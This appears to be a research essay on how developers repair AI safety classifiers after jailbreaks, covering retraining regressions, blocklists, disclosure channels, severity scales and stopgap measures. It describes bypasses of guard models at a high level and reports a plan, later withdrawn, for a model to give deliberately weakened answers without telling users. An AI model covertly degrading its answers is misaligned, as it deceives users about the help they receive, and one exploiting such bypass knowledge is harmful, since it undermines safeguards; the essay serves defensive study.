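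Ghiani and colleagues measured this problem in detectors for malicious Android apps, which need regular updates because malware keeps changing. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. They learned from new samples with little or no access to old ones, so these percentages don't apply directly to safety classifiers whose developers keep their data. Those classifiers still face the same risk, because attackers can reuse old bypasses just as they reuse old malware, often with slight modifications. The researchers roughly halved the number of these misses by adding a penalty during training whenever the new version's output moved away from the old version's, with extra weight on inputs that the old version had classified correctly.

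Keeping all the old training data reduces forgetting but still leaves many negative flips, which are inputs the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines retraining the original base model on old and new data together. The resulting model is better on average but still has a high negative flip rate.

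Developers can miss lost blocks if they recheck only the borderline cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that flips can also affect inputs that the old model classified with high confidence. Replaying old bypasses word for word isn't enough either. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which the model still classifies an input correctly but is easier to fool with a slightly altered version of it.

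The best published record of repeated retraining in a live product is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese security company Sangfor. The company retrained its small guard model six times between April and June 2026, each time from the base model on all the data it had kept. It scored each version with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests. A new version could go live only if it scored at least 95 on the new threat and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one, so Sangfor could release a version that had lost some earlier protection.

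In practice the model kept what it had learned. On test sets from Sangfor's traffic, its F1 score for a threat it had already trained against never fell by more than one point from one version to the next. Scores for threats it had not yet trained against moved much more. When the researchers retrained the model to catch misinformation about territorial disputes, its score on an unrelated bypass technique fell from 78.2 to 70.8, and recovered only when they trained against that technique four versions later. Some of the fall could come from wrongly blocked requests rather than missed attacks, because F1 counts both, but no release rule guarded against the drop. F1 also summarizes results across a whole test set, so even a stable score could hide changes in how the model classified individual requests.

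Some researchers want to rule out such losses mathematically. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) looks for the largest region of parameter values in which performance on earlier tasks is guaranteed, so developers can retrain safely within it. The guarantee covers only earlier tasks the developer has data for, and a smaller region leaves less freedom to learn the new task.

### Microsoft's blocked terms in Copilot Designer, 2024

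Copilot Designer was Microsoft's image generator, built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, reported internally that it produced violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. In early March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, and to Microsoft's board, and CNBC reported on the letters.

Within days Microsoft had blocked several prompts, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). Stuff (2024) tried them and got a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines. Microsoft told CNBC that it was "putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its safety filters. The generator also began warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

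Microsoft's blocklist repair was quick, and journalists could confirm it in a minute, but it blocked phrases that had led to the faulty images rather than the images themselves. Blocking "pro choice", an ordinary political label, also stopped people who wanted a harmless campaign poster. Problems that did not depend on the listed phrases remained, such as violent car crashes and copyright infringement, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024). OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that Microsoft had used the same kind of repair four months earlier, after users made images that infringed Disney's rights.

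IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the misspelling "pro choce" also triggered the block, which suggests more than a bare list of phrases. Microsoft may have listed the misspelling, used a normaliser that tolerates small errors, or put a learned filter behind the block. Outsiders could not tell which from the block message alone.

The product has since changed. Microsoft's *Designer improvements with DALL-E-3 (Bing Image Creator)* (2024) explains that the company had brought Bing Image Creator under the Designer name, but by November 2025 Microsoft was again offering a tool called Bing Image Creator. Users of that tool could choose between DALL-E 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Microsoft's own MAI-Image-1, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025). A word list can stay in use when the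 model changes because it doesn't depend on the model, but it is unclear whether Microsoft kept the 2024 terms.

### Cylance's repair of a learned malware detector, 2019

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to score files as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that simple changes to a malicious file could make the network score it as harmless while the malware still worked. They reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried. Cylance reported 50% in its own tests.

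Within three days BlackBerry (2019) had repaired the version that scored files in the cloud, and it promised an update for customers' computers in the next few days. It disputed that the bypass was universal. The repair had three parts:

- new controls in the software that reads a file, to detect tampering before it could affect the score;
- changes to the model so that it would notice if a few features carried too much weight;
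- removal of the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Only the second part clearly changed how the learned model evaluates its input. The other two changed what information the model received. None of the three added the files that Skylight Cyber had modified to a blocklist. Doing so would have been pointless because attackers could make new ones at will. BlackBerry also described machine-learning models as "living models" that need periodic retraining.

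Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that the flaw was "fully remediated", according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which catalogues software flaws, was less confident. It expected the patch to stop Skylight Cyber's specific method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room for other bypasses. The center inferred this from attacks that had fooled similar neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such tampering harder.

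BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to attack the repaired version. BlackBerry (2019) reported that September that SE Labs had modified common malware with Skylight Cyber's techniques and some additional ones, and that the new version caught every variation. This evidence is limited because BlackBerry requested the test and its announcement does not give the number of variations. It is still better evidence than a replay of the original files, because SE Labs also tried techniques that were not in the original report. It shows that a repaired classifier can catch variants nobody has listed, which a blocklist cannot do. It does not refute the center's prediction, which was about attackers who would study the new version to find a new weakness.

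BlackBerry agreed in December 2024 to sell Cylance to the security company Arctic Wolf. The sale was complete by early February 2025, according to SecurityBrief US's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry's Cylance* (2025). Arctic Wolf now sells the technology in its Aurora Endpoint Security products.

### Combining lists and classifiers

The CERT Coordination Center advised security companies to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning. Antivirus products commonly do this. A signature identifies a known malicious file, and it gives the same verdict after every update. It fails if someone alters the file slightly, so a learned detector handles the variants. A hybrid of this kind blocks *x* if

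$$n(x) \in B \quad \text{or} \quad s(x;\theta) \ge \tau$$

Retraining changes the classifier's parameters θ but not the blocklist, so an input that matches an entry stays blocked. A developer who learns of a bypass can list the reported prompts the same day and retrain the classifier afterwards. The entries can stay in place in case the new version misses prompts that the old one caught (negative flips). When testing a new version, though, the developer should turn the list off, because otherwise the test won't reveal listed prompts that the classifier has started to miss.

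Lists of exceptions are riskier. A developer may want to exempt harmless material that the classifier keeps blocking. Exempting a file by its exact fingerprint is safe because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. But if an exemption covers anything that resembles trusted material, attackers can exploit it by imitating that material.

Some hybrids extend the blocklist beyond exact matches. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers blocked successful attacks from the first round and new sentences close to them in meaning. Their method guaranteed an upper limit on the share of paraphrases that would get through, but only for paraphrases of the kind their own language model writes. A human attacker may write quite different ones.

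Developers of language-model products can buy or build a blocklist and a classifier separately. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists programmable guardrails, for which developers write explicit rules, as a separate category from learned guard models.

### Where blocklists remain the better tool

A blocklist works best when the target is a specific item rather than a meaning. Examples include known malicious files, stolen passwords, web addresses that host malware and accounts banned for abuse. For these, a classifier adds little except a chance of error. The same is true of bypass prompts that people copy word for word from the internet. A blocklist entry stops everyone who pastes the prompt unchanged, and for a widely shared prompt that may be most users.

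Blocklists are also better when someone has to account for each decision. A developer can identify the entry that caused a block, count how many past requests it would have affected, and delete it if it does more harm than good. Deleting it restores the previous behaviour exactly, except for requests that another entry also catches. With a classifier, the developer can go back to an older version, but that also discards everything else the newer one learned. Retraining without the unwanted examples produces a new model, which may differ from both.

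Adding a word to a blocklist is also faster than retraining a classifier. It takes minutes, whereas even Sangfor's largely automated process takes 16 to 24 hours to retrain its guard model against a new threat, including about two hours of human work.

A blocklist's effects can be predictable and still harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* cites 2021 research which found that word lists for removing pornography also removed harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. Everyone could read those lists and work out what they would catch. They removed harmless writing because some words have both innocent and objectionable uses, which a filter that looks only at the word cannot tell apart.

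## How bypasses are reported and graded for severity

A developer can block a prompt or retrain a classifier only once it knows about the bypass. Many of the people who find bypasses work outside the company, and most developers give them no official way to report one. When a report gets through, the developer usually decides alone how serious the bypass is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and then an industry body published scales for grading severity. A common scale makes grades easier to compare, but it still matters a great deal who applies it.

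### Who finds bypasses

Developers employ red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They also pay outside researchers through bug bounties and work with government testers such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as the think tank CNAS (2026) describes. Academics, customers and hobbyists also find bypasses without being asked.

An internal red team can report a bypass directly to the people who train the classifier, but an independent researcher first has to find out who those people are. The independent researcher also takes a legal risk, because testing a bypass usually means asking a model for dangerous content, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Many companies promise not to take legal action against security researchers who act in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*,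 warn that these promises may not cover bypasses. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Both know the process from dealing with developers over their own findings, but they also have a stake in the debate.

### Where a finder can send a report

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting bypasses. Both run bounty programmes for bypasses that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted onto the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades the submission against criteria that the researcher never sees. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing bypasses without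 the company's consent, even those it has already resolved. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The agreements also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. This matters because bypasses often work on several companies' models with little change. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published a note on two bypasses that worked on different services with almost identical wording. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek were among the services it listed as affected by one of the bypasses.

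Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without signing an agreement. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can also tell other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. After the June shutdown, Anthropic needed to show that it took such reports seriously. The timing supports their view. A more charitable explanation is that a software flaw exposed by a bypass can be repaired, whereas instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the developer has closed the bypass. That is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why researchers can't describe a closed bypass in general terms.

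Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from any vulnerability programmes they run, which cover conventional security flaws such as ways into other users' accounts. Google instead points people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints carries a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool lets the user describe the method behind a bypass, which a developer needs to know to train against it. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address.

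Some reports go through third parties. CERT/CC has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that feeds reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, says it receives hundreds of submissions a month.

Developers can also warn one another privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Its *Publications* page lists a progress update from February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting from May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. When a researcher who finds a bypass is bound by a non-disclosure agreement, the information-sharing agreement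 may be the only way that the news reaches a second company.

### Reproducing a finding

Before a report is graded, somebody has to check that the bypass works, and in most programmes the developer does this. Checking is harder than with ordinary software because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the developer may have updated the classifier since the report. A useful report gives the exact prompts, the model, the date, and the number of failed and successful attempts, which is stronger evidence than screenshots of a few alarming answers.

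The checker also has to judge whether the answers are useful. Someone who doesn't know chemistry may mistake a fluent but useless answer for a real recipe. Judging answers on weapons-related subjects requires specialists, and few independent researchers have access to them.

People may even disagree about whether there was a bypass at all. Willison (2026) quotes a denial that Amazon's June finding was one.

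### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The company said that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that they also had no common way to compare safeguards, because each developer described its own in its own terms.

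The scale covers only cybersecurity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a bypass on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if only some outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.
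- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

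The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both concern expertise. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A bypass could help experts a great deal and still require hours of careful prompting.

If *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* are the four scores in that order, the provisional level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ \text{band}(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

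where "band" converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the other three axes do not matter. The final level can be higher than *L*₀ but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to repair; and a bypass that becomes much worse in combination with other known ones.

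A bypass technique scores 0 on the discoverability axis while a trusted researcher keeps the report confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. Publication can therefore raise the bypass's grade even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but a low grade may depend on the reporter's silence, so it is a poor reason to delay the repair.

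Anthropic explains how to assign a severity level to a bypass, but not what a developer must do at each level. In conventional security, companies often tie severity grades to repair deadlines. Anthropic's scale so far only provides terms for discussing bypasses, and developers still decide separately whether to suspend access, retrain a classifier or wait.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a severity grade can change while the model's output stays the same. Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

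Suppose someone bypasses a model's safeguards in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could find the flaw at that time, so capability gain is above zero and graders go on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this one flaw, breadth is 0, which keeps the total down. But graders could still raise the final level because the output is a new critical flaw in widely used software.

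If someone uses a bypass to get the same finding from a present-day model, the attacker gains nothing, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could match the results of the June bypass, so that finding would also be CJS-0.

Grading against current tools stops developers from treating every leak of public information as an emergency, but it also makes the grade depend on other companies. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, bypasses of everyone else's models become less severe on this scale, because an attacker can use the competitor's model instead. The grade reasonably describes the attacker's options, but it can mislead developers who use it to guide repairs, because the classifier has failed just as badly whatever other tools exist. A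 bypass graded zero in severity on today's model may also work on the next one, which may have abilities that no other tool can match.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. As Kumari reports, the Forum wants a common method for measuring attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. It uses four ratings from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, two of them measure severity and two measure likelihood:

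| Rating | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (severity) | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks comparable to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope (severity) | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment (likelihood) | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
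| Ease of discovery (likelihood) | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. A bypass that offers nothing new cannot be rated serious, however high it scores for scope or ease, and one that offers a great deal cannot fall below a certain rating even if its other scores are low. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain limits the rating only when it is zero, and otherwise it is one of four numbers added together.

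Tom's Hardware illustrates a rating of zero with an attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a bypass that gets a model to carry one out is useful to an attacker but no better than the alternatives. The rating rises if the model can carry out the attack better than anything on sale. The Forum stresses that a bypass rated zero can still do harm, and it wants developers to handle such bypasses through their usage policies and the ordinary rating systems for software flaws.

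A bypass can get the top scope score of 3, named "universal", by working in two unrelated categories, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It could still fail on most other forbidden tasks, so a 3 doesn't mean the bypass is universal.

The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, including a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum but found no confirmation that the company helped write the new text. The overlap would be unsurprising either way, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum and worked with Anthropic on the July draft.

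The Forum invited comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. The definitions in the table may therefore change.

### A score without capability gain

Other scales give quite different answers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that mostly measures how widely a technique works:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25\,v + 0.15\,m + 0.3\,r + 0.3\,f)$$

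Here *v* is the share of tested vendors affected, *m* the share of tested models affected, *r* the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *f* the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, scores 6.95.

The formula doesn't account for whether attackers could get the same information elsewhere. A technique that worked perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 even if all the answers were in a public library, but it would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. The formula can also understate danger. A perfect bypass of one model out of ten, from one vendor out of five, could score at most 6.65, even if that model were far more capable than the others.

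0DIN's score helps sort many techniques by how many products they affect, and it requires no judgement about what criminals can already do. Anthropic and the Forum try to measure the danger a bypass adds, which is closer to what governments want to know but much harder for outsiders to check.

### Developers grade their own bypasses

Developers have a reason to give bypasses low severity grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, even though it has contacts at most of the companies. Private grading criteria make the problem worse, since a bypass that one company puts in its most serious category may barely count at another.

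Anthropic's rule against lowering a grade only partly solves this problem, because it applies after graders have chosen the four scores. The most important choice is whether capability gain is zero. That depends on which other models and tools graders compare and how hard they try with each one, so a developer that wants a zero could make those decisions in a way that produces it.

Letting developers grade a bypass first has practical advantages. Only the developer can easily run its model without safeguards to see how much of the model's ability the bypass has unlocked. The developer also knows about other reports that could combine with the new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not insist that someone else grade first, but they ask for public criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally an appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any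 decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that safety frameworks across the industry sometimes lack independent audits, numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. An accurate severity grade is of little use if nobody in the company has the authority to act on it.

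### Agreements that silence finders

The best argument for non-disclosure agreements is that publishing a working bypass gives it to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements still apply after the company fixes the bypass, when secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation. Governments and the public then learn little about how often bypasses occur or how long fixes take.

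One proposal is to narrow researchers' confidentiality agreements. Researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a fixed period ends. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. This follows older practice in software security, where researchers usually stayed silent for a few months while the company repaired the flaw, but could still tell affected parties privately.

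Publishing a bypass can be riskier than publishing a software flaw. A patch can remove a software flaw, which makes publication fairly safe for anyone who has installed it. A retrained classifier may still miss variants of the bypass, so even a general description could help an attacker find one. This justifies waiting longer to publish some bypasses, or describing them more vaguely, but not keeping them secret permanently, especially from another developer with the same weakness.

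Strict agreements may also drive away the researchers developers want to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a researcher who found the agreement too much to ask. A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many researchers stay away. The article also cites Anthropic's warning that some people who find bypasses might sell them on the black market if there are no well-paid ways to report them. By that reasoning, Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme gives people a way to report bypasses but no financial incentive to do so instead of selling them.

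### Reports that go unanswered

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Michael Fire of Ben-Gurion University and his co-author Lior Rokach also warned several developers about a universal bypass. According to Futurism, some companies did not respond, and others said the bypass fell outside their bounty programmes.

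iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes a security researcher's complaint from December 2026. According to the article, he had reported two bypasses of Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". He tried one again shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing and found that the same prompts still worked. He says that Anthropic did not answer his emails about it, and that even the most basic blocklist would have dealt with the problem.

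Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and the complaint rests on the researcher's word. If he is right, the company may have closed the report without a repair, or repaired one model and not its successor. A later round of retraining may also have undone the repair. He has a point about the blocklist if the prompts really were identical. But one reproducible failure would show only that this repair did not last, not how often Anthropic's repairs fail.

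Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear liability, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company later. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, and OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, a position it later withdrew. This evidence shows that developers care about liability, but not that this concern led any of them to ignore a particular report. Another possible explanation is the number of reports. Fable 5's private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, all of which had to be read. A company with a small safety team could easily miss a serious report among hundreds of worthless ones, though it could at least confirm that each report had arrived.

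### Whether repairs should have deadlines

Developers set their own timetables for repairs and need not promise to act. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for bypasses because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after training on a few examples.

The two sides seem to have different repairs in mind. Developers can block a reported technique quickly, as Anthropic's June fix and Sangfor's retraining show. Making a model resistant to unreported techniques takes long-term work, and no deadline can guarantee it. Google's argument is therefore a fair objection to promising a complete fix by a set date, but a weak one to accepting reports, because a developer that knows about a bypass can restrict access or watch for the technique while it works on a better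 fix.

A sensible deadline would specify what the developer must deliver, such as blocking the reported technique within 30 days and publishing the block rate, so that an outsider could check the result. A deadline to "fix the bypass" could lead to the same dispute over the word "fix" that Anthropic had with the White House.

### The clearing-house proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this process. It would accept reports year-round from researchers whose identity it had verified and grade them against one set of criteria, and outside specialists would check the answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the bypass before the researcher could publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The organisation would also hold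 shared data for training classifiers, and publish figures on how many bypasses each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

This proposal would address most of the complaints above. Researchers would have one place to report to, every affected company would hear about a bypass, and a developer could no longer dismiss a finding by giving it a low grade. But it also creates new problems. A collection of working bypasses would be a valuable target for thieves. An organisation funded by developers might hesitate to embarrass them. And a developer that ignores reports today could refuse to join, unless a law or its customers gave it a reason to take part.

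CERT/CC, the model for the proposal, has already handled bypasses of this kind, with mixed results. One of the two bypasses in its April 2025 note is called "Inception". The bypass in the December 2026 complaint has the same name, and the complainant worked with people from CERT/CC's parent institute, so it is probably the same bypass. If so, an independent coordinator got the problem published and the affected companies named, but at least one of those companies may still have been vulnerable more than a year and a half later. Figures on repair times would not have shown this, because the report already counted as resolved. To detect it, the clearing house would have to retest old bypasses whenever a developer released a new model or updated its classifiers.

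## Suspension, fallback models and wider blocking as temporary measures

A developer that has confirmed a bypass usually has to wait for the repair. Sangfor needs about a day to retrain its small guard model, and Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to produce the June classifier for Fable 5. In the meantime the developer has five main options:

| Measure | What it stops | How fast it works | Who bears the cost |
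|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | All use, including every bypass | Hours | Every user |
| Limit access to verified users | Attackers who can't or won't identify themselves | Hours if a verification scheme exists, otherwise weeks or longer | Everyone not yet verified |
| Ban accounts | Known attackers, until they open new accounts | Minutes, once someone has identified them | Mostly attackers, plus anyone banned by mistake |
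| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Answers from the stronger model to requests the classifier flags | At once, if the fallback already exists | Users whose harmless requests the classifier flags |
| Lower the threshold | Bypass attempts that score just under the old threshold | Minutes, plus time for testing | People whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones |

The speeds are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish them.

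When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said it would start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed a bypass of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. It did not say what those mitigations would be. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Suspending the model or banning accounts

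Suspension works even if nobody yet understands the bypass, but it is the least targeted measure. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every Fable 5 user because it could not tell which ones were foreign nationals. A developer can limit a suspension to one group only if it can already identify that group's members, so it has to build any verification scheme before the emergency.

Account bans affect far fewer people, but they work poorly against organised groups. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of Fable 5's successor, describes industrial-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic responded by removing a feature the copiers relied on, starting with new accounts to avoid disrupting existing customers. Removing a feature can be a useful quick restriction when a technique depends on it, because opening another account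 doesn't restore it.

To ban attackers, a developer must also be able to find them in its logs. Anthropic originally required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days. In September it announced a system that keeps business customers' data in cloud storage they control, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until that system was ready. Anthropic temporarily has less data from those customers to search for attacks spread over many requests. The risk may be small if they are mostly established companies.

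### Falling back to a weaker model

Fallback begins only after the classifier has flagged a request, so a technique that fools the classifier also avoids the fallback. In an emergency, fallback mainly helps by making wider blocking easier to tolerate. A user whose harmless request gets blocked still receives an answer, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Fable 5.

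When the classifier flags a request, fallback limits an attacker to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently in all the company's tests of hacking ability. Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8, its fallback for cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the classifiers continuing to fire, and a bypass stops them from firing.

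The disruption to honest users depends on the task. Someone who asks a single question may hardly notice that a weaker model answered it, but an interruption can ruin a long automated task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. In most of Anthropic's other tests, an Opus model took over and finished the task.

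Anthropic also tried a hidden alternative to fallback. At launch, Fable 5 was to give deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Anthropic apologised the next day and switched to a visible fallback. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of blocks altogether.

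One argument for hiding a downgrade is security, because attackers can use a visible notice to learn which wordings failed. But hiding the downgrade leaves honest users relying on bad answers they believe are the model's best. If the fallback is visible, they can rephrase the request or use another product.

### The safety margin

A developer can lower the threshold after a bypass, or it can set a low threshold from the start. Anthropic did the latter with Fable 5 and gave it a wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic explains which requests fall into the margin by sorting cybersecurity work into four categories:

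| Category | Examples | Why Anthropic puts them there | What the Fable 5 classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | They help attackers far more than defenders | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates real attacks | Block everything, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
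| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | The work is mostly defensive | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | There is little or no chance of abuse | Allow everything |

The safety margin is mostly low-risk dual-use requests, with some benign ones. Anthropic blocks them because they can be hard to distinguish from high-risk requests.

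Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find software flaws that other models could also find, but not those that only a top expert would spot. A request to check a file for flaws can read the same in both cases, and it may be unclear how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it. A classifier that checks only the request therefore has to block some easy cases to stop the hard ones.

The margin also absorbs some bypasses. Suppose that a request's score *s* rises with its danger, that the classifier blocks at τ, and that requests are truly dangerous only from a higher score *h*. The margin is then the range from τ to *h*. If a bypass lowers every score by δ, a request gets through when

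$$s - \delta < \tau, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s < \tau + \delta$$

The bypass lets through only requests in the margin, making it what Anthropic calls a minor bypass, as long as δ is no larger than *h* − τ. For example, suppose *h* is 0.6 and a bypass lowers scores by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it lets through requests that would have scored up to 0.7, some of which are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.3, it lets through only requests that would have scored below 0.5, which are all in the margin.

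Real bypasses affect scores less evenly. One technique might barely change the scores of most requests but greatly lower those of one dangerous kind, and a wider margin would do little to block that kind. Classifiers also give some dangerous requests low scores even when no one is using a bypass.

Anthropic's definition of a minor bypass is somewhat looser than this model, because it includes bypasses that sometimes go beyond the margin into "ambiguously harmful behavior". Amazon's June finding could therefore count as minor despite the exploit code.

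### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering a threshold changes one number and needs no training. The cost comes from the huge majority of users who ask for nothing dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 990 (99%) | 999 (99.9%) | +9 |
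| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 (0.1%) | 99,990 (1%) | +89,991 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 9% | 1% | −8 points |

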